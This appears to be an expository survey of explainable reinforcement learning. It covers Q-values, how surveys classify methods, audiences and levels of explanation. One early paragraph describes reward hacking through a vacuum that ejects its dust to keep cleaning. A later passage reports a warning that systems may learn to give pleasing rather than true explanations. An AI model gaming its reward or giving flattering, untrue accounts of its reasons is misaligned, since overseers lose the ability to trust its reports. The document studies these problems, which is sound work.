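# Explaining reinforcement learning agents to developers, domain experts and end users

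## Reinforcement learning agents and the people who need them explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a score for the result. It repeats this until its choices earn high scores. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play Go, robots that handle objects and systems that manage traffic. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the set of methods that make an agent's individual decisions, or its behaviour as a whole, understandable to people.

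Developers, domain experts and end users want different things from an explanation. A developer builds, trains, tests or repairs the agent. A domain expert, such as a doctor or an air traffic controller, is skilled in the task the agent performs but need not know any machine learning. An end user uses the agent or is affected by it, and is expert in neither the task nor machine learning. Most of the literature concerns agents in games, robots, control and advice, but developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, a use that Bista (2026) covers in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Explanation methods for this use have begun to appear. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), for example, presents one that traces a model's answer back to the training examples behind it.

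### How an agent chooses

A robot that carries parcels around a warehouse might, for example, reach a junction. Its state is the information it has at that moment: its position, its battery level, the parcel on board and its sensor readings of the aisles ahead. Its available actions are to turn left or right. After each action it receives a reward, which is a number determined by a rule the designer wrote. The rule might give +10 for a delivery, −0.1 for every step and −20 for a collision.

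The agent has only that rule to guide it, so a careless rule can produce strange behaviour. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) mentions a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning. Researchers call this reward hacking, and developers want explanations partly so that they can catch it.

The agent's aim is a high total of rewards over time, and the next reward matters only as part of that total. The total is the return:

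$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the +10 for a delivery on the tenth step from now counts as 10 × 0.95⁹, or about 6.3.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Many agents build theirs on Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose that at this junction the robot has a Q-value of 6.2 for left and 5.8 for right. The usual policy takes the action with the highest one:

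$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

So the robot turns left. (Some agents learn a policy directly and have no Q-values to inspect, which limits the explanations a developer can build for them.)

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning values like 6.2. The agent starts with rough guesses and corrects them as it goes. Say the robot turns left, loses 0.1 for the step, and arrives at a junction whose best Q-value is 6.8. That step is evidence that left is worth −0.1 + 0.95 × 6.8 = 6.36, so the algorithm raises the 6.2 slightly. Over many trips, these corrections carry the value of a delivery back, junction by junction, to much earlier turns.

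The Q-value of 6.2 and the gap of 0.4 are both estimates, in the units the designer chose for the reward. It is easy to misread the Q-value as a probability and the gap as a measure of confidence.

### What the neural network adds

In a tiny warehouse, a designer could keep the Q-values in a table with one row per state, and anyone could look up the row for this junction. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that large or continuous state spaces make such exact storage impossible. A robot's camera, for example, will rarely capture the same image twice. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The network takes a state as input and outputs Q-values or an action, even for states that did not appear in training.

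A developer can print out every parameter in the policy network, but no single parameter stands for "aisle" or "parcel", and each decision depends on a great many parameters at once. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) describes such policies as very hard, perhaps impossible, to interpret.

### Why an agent is harder to explain than an image classifier

Image classifiers are neural networks too, and much of the work on explaining AI began with them. Some of that work also applies to reinforcement learning agents. As Gajcin and Dusparic observe, a classifier maps a picture to a label and an agent maps a state to an action, so a method for finding which parts of the input mattered can run on either.

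This may be the wrong question to ask about an agent. A classifier's answer about one picture has no effect on the next picture, and in training each picture came with a correct label. Nobody can label the robot's left turn as correct in the same way, because whether it was a good turn depends on how the rest of the trip went, and that depended on a hundred other turns. If the parcel arrives late, it is not clear which turn caused the delay. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that, because rewards come late, an important action may earn no positive reward of its own. A developer who scans the log for big rewards will find the delivery but miss the turn that made it possible.

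Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent must pick up a coloured key and take it to the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, and stepping on ice carries a small chance of a large penalty. If someone asks why the agent moved right, a good answer could cite a past event (it picked up the blue key), a goal several moves ahead (it is heading for the blue lock), or its priorities (it ranks speed above safety, and the quick route crosses ice). Highlighting the squares that influenced the move would leave the questioner to guess at all of this. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues make the same criticism of importance scores for inputs, which can show what influenced an action but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences.

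A Q-value combines all the future reward an agent expects into one number. The robot's 6.2 could mean a single delivery about ten steps away, two smaller rewards sooner, or a large reward with some risk of a crash. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by modifying the estimator to predict the next several rewards separately.

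There is now at least one clear counterexample to the claim that trained agents do not explicitly reason about their future. According to the 2019 paper on interestingness elements, which made that claim, the policy simply dictates an action. On that view, "it turned left to reach the loading bay" describes what training rewarded and not anything that happened in the robot at the junction. The counterexample comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, in which Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. Nobody had built a planning procedure or an explicit model of the game into this agent.

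The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would next step onto it and from which side, and whether it would next push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Their combined predictions traced connected paths from boxes to targets, and in some levels the agent dropped a route that looked promising but could not work and formed a longer one. The researchers then altered the internal activity to make the agent form and carry out different plans. This result matters most because it shows that the plan helps cause the agent's moves.

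This result comes from one agent on one puzzle, and the agent's network has a grid-shaped memory that suits the board unusually well, so a warehouse robot may not plan in the same way. The result does show that the reason for an action can lie many steps ahead and still be physically present in the network when the agent acts. A developer has to test whether a given agent has such a plan, because an explanation that mentions a goal may describe the mechanism or may just be a convenient way of talking.

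### Kinds of explanation

Researchers commonly describe explanations as local if they cover one decision, such as a robot's left turn, and global if they cover the whole policy, for instance by showing how the robot generally behaves at junctions. A common form of global explanation is the policy summary, a short selection of the agent's behaviour.

An intrinsic explanation comes directly from a policy designed to be readable, such as a small decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions). A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training to a policy that people can't read. According to Puiutta and Veith, readable policies give accurate explanations but tend to perform worse, while post-hoc methods don't affect performance but make a simple, satisfying explanation harder to get.

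Post-hoc methods always raise the question of fidelity, which is how closely the explanation matches what produces the behaviour. A developer can train a decision tree to copy the robot's neural network, but Milani and colleagues point out that the resulting explanation describes the tree rather than the network, even if the two agree nearly everywhere. They also warn that plain-language explanations can sound plausible without being grounded in the agent's decision process, and can raise people's trust without giving them a reason for it.

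A saliency map is an image that marks the parts of the input that most affect the agent's choice. To make one, a developer can blur a patch of the robot's camera picture, measure how much the agent's preference for left over right changes, and repeat this across the picture.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the agent to act differently. For example, if a second robot had stood in the left-hand aisle, this one would have turned right. Some researchers also use the term for an account of what would have followed from another action. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, uses this broader sense, describing counterfactual methods as modelling alternative scenarios to show why the agent chose one action over another. The gap between left and right was only 0.4, so quite a small change might have tipped the decision, and for some readers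 that would be the most useful thing to learn.

### Three people at the junction

Suppose now that three people see the robot turn left.

The developer wants to know whether the turn points to a fault. They may ask whether the difference between 6.2 and 5.8 is real or just noise in the estimates, which sensor reading made the robot choose left, and whether it would still go left if someone moved the strip of yellow tape on the floor. The last question is about spurious cues, which are features that coincided with the right action in training but have nothing to do with the task.

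The shift supervisor, the domain expert, knows the warehouse far better than the developer and has probably never heard of a Q-value. The supervisor asks whether left was sensible given that the lorry leaves at four, whether the robot has taken account of the pallets in aisle seven, and whether to override it. The two Q-values help only once somebody translates them into minutes, parcels or risk. One way to begin is reward decomposition, which splits each Q-value into named parts such as delivery, delay and collision.

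The passer-by wants to know whether the robot will stop if she steps out, and she may not care why it turned. She needs a mental model, a picture of how the robot works that is good enough for her to predict its next move.

*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on what people like her would ask. The researchers showed 100 people recruited online short videos and written reports of robots doing housework, and collected 1,893 questions. The most common questions, at 21.4%, were about details of what the robot had done. Why-questions, which most research on explainable robots tries to answer, made up 9.8%, and participants rated them second-lowest in importance among the twelve categories. They rated questions about how the robot would handle difficulties and make sure it acted correctly as the most important. Self-described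 novices asked more about plain facts, while people with more experience of robots asked more about how the robot makes decisions and handles difficulties.

These participants imagined their questions without a robot present, and only four of the hundred had ever programmed one. The study therefore supports a difference between more and less experienced members of the public, but it cannot show what developers or warehouse supervisors would ask.

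Other authors group the audience differently. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) separates the operators who act on a system's output from the subjects affected by its decisions, and puts validators in their own group. In the warehouse, the validators would include a safety inspector, who is often overlooked when people are divided into developers, experts and end users. The same person may also need different explanations at different times. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when she first encounters it and later wants the reasoning behind its score for a particular patient. Similarly, the supervisor is likely to want a global explanation in the robot's first week and a local one when a parcel goes missing.

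### Two meanings of "level"

Writers on this subject often say that an explanation should be at the right level for its reader. "Level" can mean the amount of detail or the kind of thing the explanation is about (an input, a goal, or a whole policy). The two vary independently, as some possible explanations of the robot show.

| What it explains | With little detail | With much detail |
|---|---|---|
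| An input | "There is a pallet in the right-hand aisle." | A score for every sensor reading, showing its effect on both Q-values |
| A goal | "It is heading for bay 12." | The expected route to bay 12, with the time and reward expected at each junction |
| The whole policy | "It takes the shorter aisle unless someone is in it." | A decision tree with several hundred branches |

A request for a "higher-level" explanation is therefore ambiguous. The supervisor who makes it may want fewer numbers, or may want to hear about goals instead of sensors, and a developer who responds by shortening the list of sensor readings addresses only the first possibility. Besides the policy, Baier and colleagues include the algorithm that produced the agent's behaviour and the agent's environment among the things to explain. A supervisor may be asking about the environment, for example whether the robot's map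 still shows a rack that was taken down last month.

Cutting detail can also make an explanation less accurate. "It takes the shorter aisle unless someone is in it" is easy to remember, but it will probably be false at some junction. How much that matters to the passer-by depends on the junction.

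## How surveys classify the methods, and where the reader appears

Saulières drew on twelve earlier surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and found no standard scheme for classifying the methods. Most authors classify them by how they work or which part of the agent they explain. Dazeley and colleagues, unusually, start from a psychological theory of how people explain behaviour. Authors usually mention the people receiving the explanations either in the introduction or near the end, where they complain that researchers have neglected this audience.

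### Sorting by technique

In 2020, Puiutta and Veith published what was probably the first of these surveys. They borrowed two distinctions from work on explaining AI in general: scope (local or global) and timing (intrinsic or post-hoc). They sorted 15 methods into the four resulting categories. Only three are intrinsic, which they explain by saying it is easier to simplify a complex policy than to build a simple one that works. Three others are classed as both local and global.

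Milani and colleagues wanted categories that came from reinforcement learning itself. Their first category, feature importance, covers methods that show what in the current state led to an action. The second covers the learning process and the formal description of the task, including its reward, and the third covers long-term behaviour. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that these categories overlap. For example, a policy written as a short computer program counts as feature importance, although it also explains what the agent does in the long run. They instead sort methods by the component each one explains: the agent model, the reward, the state or the task. They put each method in one category according to its main purpose, although deciding what that purpose is still takes judgement.

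In *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, Bekkemoen (2023) reviewed ten earlier surveys and 189 studies, and divided the studies into three groups. Interpretable agents (18 studies) have policies that people can read directly. Intrinsic explainability (61) covers agents whose designers changed the network or the training to make explanations available. Post hoc explainability (112) covers methods that do not change the agent. A few studies belong to more than one group.

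Bekkemoen uses "intrinsic" in an unusual sense. The small, readable decision tree that Puiutta and Veith call an intrinsic explanation belongs to Bekkemoen's first group, not the second. This difference matters to anyone who wants to know how an explanation will affect performance. Puiutta and Veith warn that intrinsic models tend to perform worse, while Bekkemoen finds that intrinsic methods usually leave performance unchanged or improve it. These claims can both be right because they are about different methods.

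Saulières classifies methods first by what they explain and then by how they explain it. A method can explain the agent's policy, a particular sequence of actions, or a single action. The old distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods becomes one detail of how a method explains.

### One method in several places

Sorting by technique is attractive because the facts about a method don't depend on who reads its output. If so, different surveys should classify the same method in roughly the same way. Reward decomposition is a good test because so many surveys include it.

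Puiutta and Veith classify the paper as post-hoc and global. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify it as transparent (their word for intrinsic) and local, the opposite on both counts. Milani and colleagues put it under the learning process, and Saulières puts it under explanations of single actions. Bekkemoen treats an agent with decomposed Q-values as an example of intrinsic explainability.

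Some of these differences are harmless, since the surveys address different questions. The first two do contradict each other, but the way the method works settles the matter. The designer splits the reward before training starts, and the agent then learns a separate Q-value for each part. Milani and colleagues point out that a developer therefore cannot produce such an explanation post-hoc. The explanation is local because it compares actions in one state, such as left against right at the warehouse junction. Heuillet and colleagues' classification fits the method better on both counts.

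Decision trees are harder to classify. Milani and colleagues put a decision-tree policy under feature importance, because the tree shows which features led to each action. Saulières counts it as an explanation of the policy, because the method mainly produces a readable policy. I doubt that examining the trees more closely would settle the disagreement.

It also changes what the field seems to be working on. Milani and colleagues describe explanations of long-term behaviour as less studied. Saulières counts 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences, which makes the policy by far the most popular target. But about half of those 176 works concern readable policies: 54 that are readable from the start and 34 that are simpler copies of an unreadable one. Milani and colleagues would file much of that under feature importance. (The three counts add up to 279, more than the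 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, so they are not shares of that total.)

The count of 13 is so small that it would probably stay small however the methods were reclassified. Saulières suspects the influence of work on classifiers, where researchers can explain only a single prediction or the whole model. An agent also produces sequences of decisions, which fall between those two levels. A shift supervisor who asks why a parcel arrived late is asking about a series of turns, and fewer methods answer that kind of question than any other.

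### Five audiences and a column of labels

Heuillet and colleagues come closest to sorting the methods by reader. They start from a table of five audiences, which they adapted from a diagram by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues for machine learning in general.

In their table, "experts" are domain experts and other people who use a model at work, such as doctors and insurance agents. These readers want to know whether they can trust the model, and to gain scientific knowledge from it. "Users" are the people affected by a model's decisions, such as patients, who want to understand their own situation and check that the decisions are fair.

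The "developers" include researchers, data scientists and product owners as well as programmers. They want to improve the product, add functions and do research. Executives want to understand how their company uses AI and whether it complies with regulations. Regulators want to audit a model and certify that it complies with the law.

The table also lists more abstract goals for each audience. Every audience wants to be informed, but only users and regulators have fairness and privacy as goals, and only users have accessibility. None of this is specific to reinforcement learning, and a bank could use the same table for a program that scores loan applications.

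Heuillet and colleagues then apply the audiences to reinforcement learning in a second table. It has 15 entries, each a method with its task, its algorithm, the form of its explanations and a "target", meaning the audience it is for. An entry can have several targets. The column comes out as follows:

| Target audience | Entries that include it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 14 |
| Users | 5 |
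| Developers | 3 |
| Executives | 2 |
| Regulators | 0 |

Nine of the entries target only experts. The only entry that doesn't target experts is the work on interestingness elements, which picks out video highlights of an agent playing the arcade game Frogger and targets only users. No entry targets someone like the safety inspector at the warehouse.

Heuillet and colleagues appear to have assigned these labels using their own judgement. They describe no procedure for assigning them and no test in which different audiences tried the same explanation. They do report user studies of two of the methods, but those studies, as they describe them, evaluate a method and do not compare kinds of reader. The two entries marked as suitable for executives are reward decomposition and a method that answers questions with causal chains. Both were demonstrated on games, and Heuillet and colleagues offer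 no evidence that either was shown to an executive.

The count of 14 methods for experts is also less clear than it looks. The first table defines an expert as somebody like a doctor, yet the methods marked for experts alone include one that displays a neural network's attention weights (numbers for how strongly it relates one object in view to another) and one that combines learned tasks through formulas in Boolean logic. It is hard to see how a doctor would use either. In their discussion, Heuillet and colleagues write that representation learning and several related approaches mostly target "technical domain experts and researchers", but their first table groups researchers with developers. Some of the 14 are probably methods for developers. The conclusion is also confusing, because it lists developers and end users among the audiences that nobody has yet approached, although both appear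 in the column.

Gajcin and Dusparic claim that most explanation methods in AI serve developers and expert users. The column seems to support this, but only because "expert" there covers everyone from doctors to machine learning researchers. If it covered only domain experts such as doctors, the column would show that most methods are meant for them and few for developers, which nobody seems to believe.

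### Readers who also teach the agent

Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, begin with people and what they are doing. They discuss training in which humans rate the agent's behaviour, advise it on actions, choose between options or demonstrate the task. They consider lay people, domain experts and machine learning specialists.

Taking part gives a person a new reason to want an explanation. A forester who corrects a robot's route through a wood, to adapt their running example, needs to see what the robot has learned so far and what difference the last correction made. Otherwise the next piece of advice is a guess. (Qing and colleagues also give room to people who supply an agent with knowledge, though they treat them mainly as a way to get better performance and better explanations.)

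Retzlaff and colleagues divide the life of an agent into four phases and suggest explanations for each.

| Phase | Who reads | What they are doing | Suggested explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Reinforcement learning specialists | Defining the problem, the states, the actions and the reward | Counterfactuals, answers to queries about the policy, decision rules |
| Learning | Domain experts and specialists | Giving feedback, advice and demonstrations | Counterfactuals, text in the reader's own language, saliency maps |
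| Evaluation | Domain experts and specialists | Testing limits and safety, deciding whether the agent is ready | Policy summaries, graphs |
| Deployment | End users | Working with the agent and deciding what to use it for | Saliency maps, tree diagrams, boxes around objects, text, lights and sounds |

This is more helpful than a column listing audiences because it ties each explanation to a task. The same specialist gets decision rules while building the agent and a summary of its behaviour when deciding whether to release it. During development, a specialist needs a quick explanation for a first look and an exhaustive one for a proper inspection, whereas an end user needs a short one that does not interrupt their work.

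The pairings are still recommendations, in an article presented as both a position paper and a survey, and some of them fit poorly with what it says about the techniques. Retzlaff and colleagues warn that saliency maps can mislead people and create false trust in a model. They also note that reading a tree diagram of grouped data takes domain knowledge. Yet they recommend both for end users, the group least equipped to notice a misleading map or understand the diagram. The lights and sounds seem much better suited to a walker who meets the forestry robot on a path.

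### How many papers include a user study

Of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as explainable reinforcement learning proper, 55 (23%) ran a user study. The same number compared their explanations with those of another method in the field, though these were not necessarily the same papers.

Earlier surveys found something similar in smaller samples. Milani and colleagues counted user studies in 12 of 49 papers (24%). Puiutta and Veith found that five of 13 methods had been evaluated for satisfaction or usefulness with non-experts, although their table lists 15 methods. The surveys cover many of the same papers, so their figures are not independent, but they suggest that user studies were uncommon throughout the period surveyed, which ends in 2024 for Saulières.

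Suppose the developers of the warehouse robot write that their explanation method suits shift supervisors. They could mean that supervisors understand the robot better with the explanation than with none, which they would have to test with supervisors. They could also mean that the explanation suits supervisors better than the alternatives, which would require testing a second method as well. From the counts alone, anywhere from 0 to 55 of the 238 papers could have both a user study and a comparison with another method.

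The other 183 papers have no user study, so their remarks about who will benefit are expectations, though perhaps well-informed ones. The studies in the 55 papers do not support every claim about readers either, because Saulières does not break the count down by who took part. A study of fifty people recruited online to watch a game can show that an explanation works for people like them, but it provides very little evidence about air traffic controllers.

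Saulières argues that every method should go through at least one user study, with domain experts, developers or lay people (the survey calls all of them "end-users", a wider use of the term than most). That may ask too much of some papers. If an explanation is meant only for a developer and leads that developer to a real fault, this is decent evidence that the explanation is useful. Researchers can also measure whether an explanation matches the policy without any participants. Skipping a user study is much harder to justify when a paper recommends its method to people who cannot check the agent for themselves.

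### Should a survey sort by technique or by reader?

The disagreement over reward decomposition supports classifying methods by technique. Two surveys contradicted each other, and a description of the method was enough to show which one was wrong. If two surveys disagreed about whether the method was for executives, someone would have to test it with executives to settle the question.

A method's technique also limits who can use it. Bekkemoen notes that post hoc methods are the only choice for someone who does not want to retrain or adjust the agent. If the warehouse bought its robot fully trained, the supervisor cannot use reward decomposition. Some methods need access to the network's internals, while others need only the agent's outputs for a set of inputs. According to Saulières, saliency maps work only for agents whose state is an image. A survey that sorted methods by reader and left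 out these requirements could send people to methods they cannot use.

But these classifications don't show whether the warehouse supervisor will understand the result. Puiutta and Veith want explanations to adapt to a person's experience and knowledge of the domain, and they cite a study in which people tended to prefer explanations of the policy to explanations of single actions. Bekkemoen says it makes sense to discuss explainability only in relation to a particular stakeholder, such as a developer, a domain expert or an end user. Yet Bekkemoen's appendix, which covers each study's scope, focus, test environment, user study and code, doesn't list the intended reader.

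I think Bekkemoen is right about the principle, but a survey cannot simply classify methods by reader. A label that applies to 14 out of 15 entries barely helps anyone choose. A deeper difficulty is that one technique can produce explanations for several people. The same decomposed Q-values from the robot might reach the developer as a bar chart, with a bar for each part of the reward, and the supervisor as the sentence "Left is slower but avoids the busy aisle". Whether the explanation suits its reader depends on the wording, the names of the parts and what the reader is trying to do, and the technique determines only some of that.

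Bekkemoen offers a way to connect the two, by listing six kinds of question that an explanation might answer:

- How does the agent work?
- What did it do, or what will it do?
- Why did it do that?
- Why did it not do something else?
- What would it do if something happened?
- How can I get it to do a particular thing?

Researchers can check which of these questions a technique can answer. For example, a simple copy of the policy can show why the agent took a specific action, but a policy summary cannot. Researchers can also find out which questions a group of people ask, as Wachowiak and colleagues did for household robots. Their participants rated questions about handling difficulties as most important, and these come closest to the fifth on the list. A designer with the passer-by in mind could start by looking for methods that answer that question.

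She might still not understand the answer. A survey could help by replacing the "target" column with a record of who tried each explanation, what question they had to answer with it and what alternative they had for comparison. Going by Saulières's figures, about three-quarters of the rows would be blank.

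## Proposed levels of explanation, and whom each level serves

A designer can learn little about what to put in an explanation from a label such as "for experts", like those in Heuillet and colleagues' audience table. Several research groups have proposed scales that sort explanations into levels by content. Some scales assign each level to a kind of reader, while others do not specify one.

### Five levels and a self-driving car

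*Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) adapts its scale from research on how much intention lies behind an animal's behaviour. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call at the sight of a snake may just be reacting, or it may be acting on a belief, such as that a predator is near. A monkey that watches a zookeeper arrive with a bucket may even be working out what the keeper intends, though researchers disagree about whether it understands the intention or only predicts the behaviour.

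Their main example is a self-driving car that has hit a person pushing a bicycle. They modelled the example on a fatal crash involving an Uber test car.

| Level | What it explains | A question it answers | A possible answer about the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive (zero-order) | The agent's reaction to the inputs it has just received | What did the car detect just before the collision? | It did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle. |
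| Disposition (first-order) | The agent's internal state, such as a goal, belief or memory, that motivated the decision | Why was the car keeping to that lane? | It was staying in the right lane for an exit ahead. |
| Social (second-order) | A decision based on the agent's model of its own or others' mental states | Why did the car not slow down for the person? | It predicted that the person would give way. |
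| Cultural (Nth-order) | A decision based on what the agent has determined that others expect of it, apart from its main objective | Why did the car not slow down for the person? | It had the right of way, and it predicted that the person would expect it to continue. |
| Meta (reflective) | The process that generated or selected an explanation | How did the car determine that the person was giving way? | A description of the prediction method and of why the software chose this reason to report. |

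A "belief" here is an internal estimate that affects the car's decisions. A social explanation is therefore possible only if the software models what other road users will do.

Social and cultural explanations answer the same questions, but a cultural one involves an extra step of prediction. Dazeley and colleagues give the example of two people walking towards each other in a shopping centre. Each steps to the left and relies on the other to do the same, which they say works in Australia but could cause a collision in the United States. Meta-explanation applies alongside all the other levels, rather than being a step above the cultural one, because someone can ask where any explanation came from.

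The levels a designer needs from this scale depend partly on the agent. A robot vacuum cleaner that people can step around needs only reactive and disposition explanations, while a car that shares the road with pedestrians also needs social and cultural ones.

The Uber crash exposes a gap in the scale. Dazeley and colleagues cite preliminary findings that the car detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake hard. But emergency braking was not enabled, in order to avoid erratic driving. None of the sample answers in the table would have explained this. The decisive choice was made by people before the journey began, and a scale built around the agent's own intentions has no level for that. (Dazeley and colleagues do mention that the real reason for a crash may be a mechanical fault or an incorrect setting.)

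### Finding a cause and telling someone about it

Dazeley and colleagues divide explanation into a cognitive process and a social process, following Tim Miller's work on how people explain things. The cognitive process identifies the causes of a decision and the changes that would have altered it. The social process is an exchange with the listener that establishes how general the explanation should be and puts it into a suitable form. They argue that this separation matters because AI systems reach decisions differently from people. A designer can extract the causes in whatever form the system has them, then adapt them to the listener.

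The proposed conversation repeats three steps. Suppose someone asks, "Why didn't the car give way to the pedestrian pushing a bicycle?" The system first interprets the question, using a model of what this person already understands. It then checks the question for false assumptions, in this case that the car detected a pedestrian. If the car did not, the system should go straight to a reactive explanation and say so. If the assumption is correct, the system answers from the highest relevant level, which here is the cultural one. From the answer about right of way, the listener can also infer that the car had detected the person.

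If the listener asks for more, the system moves down a level. The conversation ends when the listener has no more questions, rejects the explanation or changes the subject. Dazeley and colleagues decided against giving all the levels at once because the explanation would be long and full of causes that might not interest the listener.

Dazeley and colleagues warn that a system that learns from people's reactions may learn to give explanations that please them instead of true ones. Their safeguard is meta-explanation, which describes how the system produced its answer. They concede that meta-explanation may be harder to understand, which makes it a weak safeguard for end users, who have the fewest other ways to check an explanation.

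In 2023 the group adapted the levels to reinforcement learning by arranging them as a chain of causes. The agent's perceptions and others' expectations of it can change its disposition, meaning its current internal priorities. The disposition affects the goal, which affects the action, which affects the outcome. Events outside the agent's control can also enter the chain. Explanations of perceptions and actions are reactive, those of goals and dispositions are first-order, those of outside events are social, and those of expectations are cultural.

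Most existing agents lack much of this chain. An agent with one fixed goal has only perceptions, actions and outcomes to explain, all at the reactive level. Telling the shift supervisor that the warehouse robot turned left to get a high reward would not help. If the robot had separate objectives for speed and safety, "left was slower but safer" would be a first-order explanation. The group found no explanation methods in reinforcement learning that cover outside events or cultural expectations.

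### Scales that start from people

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, use situation awareness, an idea researchers developed largely for aviation, to identify what a person working with a system needs to know. A pilot has to perceive what is happening, comprehend what it means and project what will happen next. The corresponding explanations cover what the system did (level 1), why (level 2) and what it will do next or would do in other circumstances (level 3). *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) applies these levels to self-driving cars, with level 3 covering what the car would do if the scene changed.

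This scale doesn't assign each level to a particular role. In an earlier version, Sanneman and Shah gave the example of a planetary rover watched by an engineer and a scientist, who both need all three levels. At level 1, the engineer needs to know the battery charge, and the scientist needs to know how the rover classified a rock. At level 3, the engineer needs to know how far the rover can travel on the remaining charge, and the scientist whether different lighting would change the classification.

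*A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) matches levels of explanation to roles. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, the programmer writes in the beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly instead of training the agent. The implementation level is for developers and describes events in the programming language, such as the selection of a plan. The design level is for the designers who check the system against its requirements, and it refers to beliefs, goals and intentions. The domain level is for domain experts and end users, and describes behaviour in terms of the task.

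The software turns a log of everything the agent does into a story in plain sentences. Mapping rules combine events at one level into events at the level above, and other rules link each event to its cause. At the design level, for example, the software explains an action by citing a new intention, and explains that intention by citing a new goal. People in any role can choose any level. A trained neural network has no labelled goals to put in a log, so a developer would first have to find some equivalent.

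The remaining scale is a technical standard, IEEE 7001-2021 (IEEE, 2021). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which grades transparency separately for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The draft's levels for robots are summarized below for two of the groups.

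| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
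| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

For the public, the lowest level requires the machine to identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers first get documents on how the maker tested the system, and at higher levels may also get the source code and details of the training data. Lawyers get evidence about the company, such as its quality management and its assessment of ethical risks.

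A robot can reach a high level for one group without reaching it for the others. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a fictional hospital cleaning robot that needs only levels 1 and 2 for users, because it has few behaviours, but level 3 for accident investigators. The standard is practical to apply because an assessor checks whether each required property is present. However, a robot could pass at level 3 for users without anyone having measured whether its answers help people predict what it will do.

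### One braking on four scales

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, reported that their car kept stopping unexpectedly beside a traffic cone on a private track. The safety driver assumed that the cone was the cause.

The car's planner generates several possible paths and picks the one with the highest reward. It learned this reward from 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from examples of behaviour. To explain the planner's choices, the researchers replaced its final layer with a classifier that scores concepts such as "Approaching stopped vehicle", and added a new reward layer that receives only those scores. The numbers shown to the driver as an explanation therefore determine which path the planner picks.

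The stopped-vehicle score peaked shortly before the car stopped at the cone. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place. There was no stopped vehicle either, so the explanation described the planner correctly even though it was wrong about the road. Someone who read "Approaching stopped vehicle" as a description of the traffic would have misunderstood it. Such errors are common, as most of the concepts the classifier detected on test data did not match the label for the scene (its average precision was 23%).

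Four statements about this braking fall at very different points on the scales. The column for implementation, design and domain applies Yan and colleagues' levels by analogy, since they wrote them for BDI agents.

| Statement | Reactive to cultural | Situation awareness | Implementation, design, domain | Standard, for users | Standard, for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The car braked beside the cone." | None, as it gives no reason | 1 | Any | None | 2 |
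| "The stopped-vehicle score rose, and a path that stops got the highest reward." | Reactive | 2 | Implementation | 3, if the user can follow it | 4 |
| "The car stopped because it registered a stopped vehicle ahead." | Reactive | 2 | Design | 3 | 4 |
| "It would have stopped there without the cone." | Reactive | 3 | None, as the log holds only what happened | 4 | None, for the same reason |

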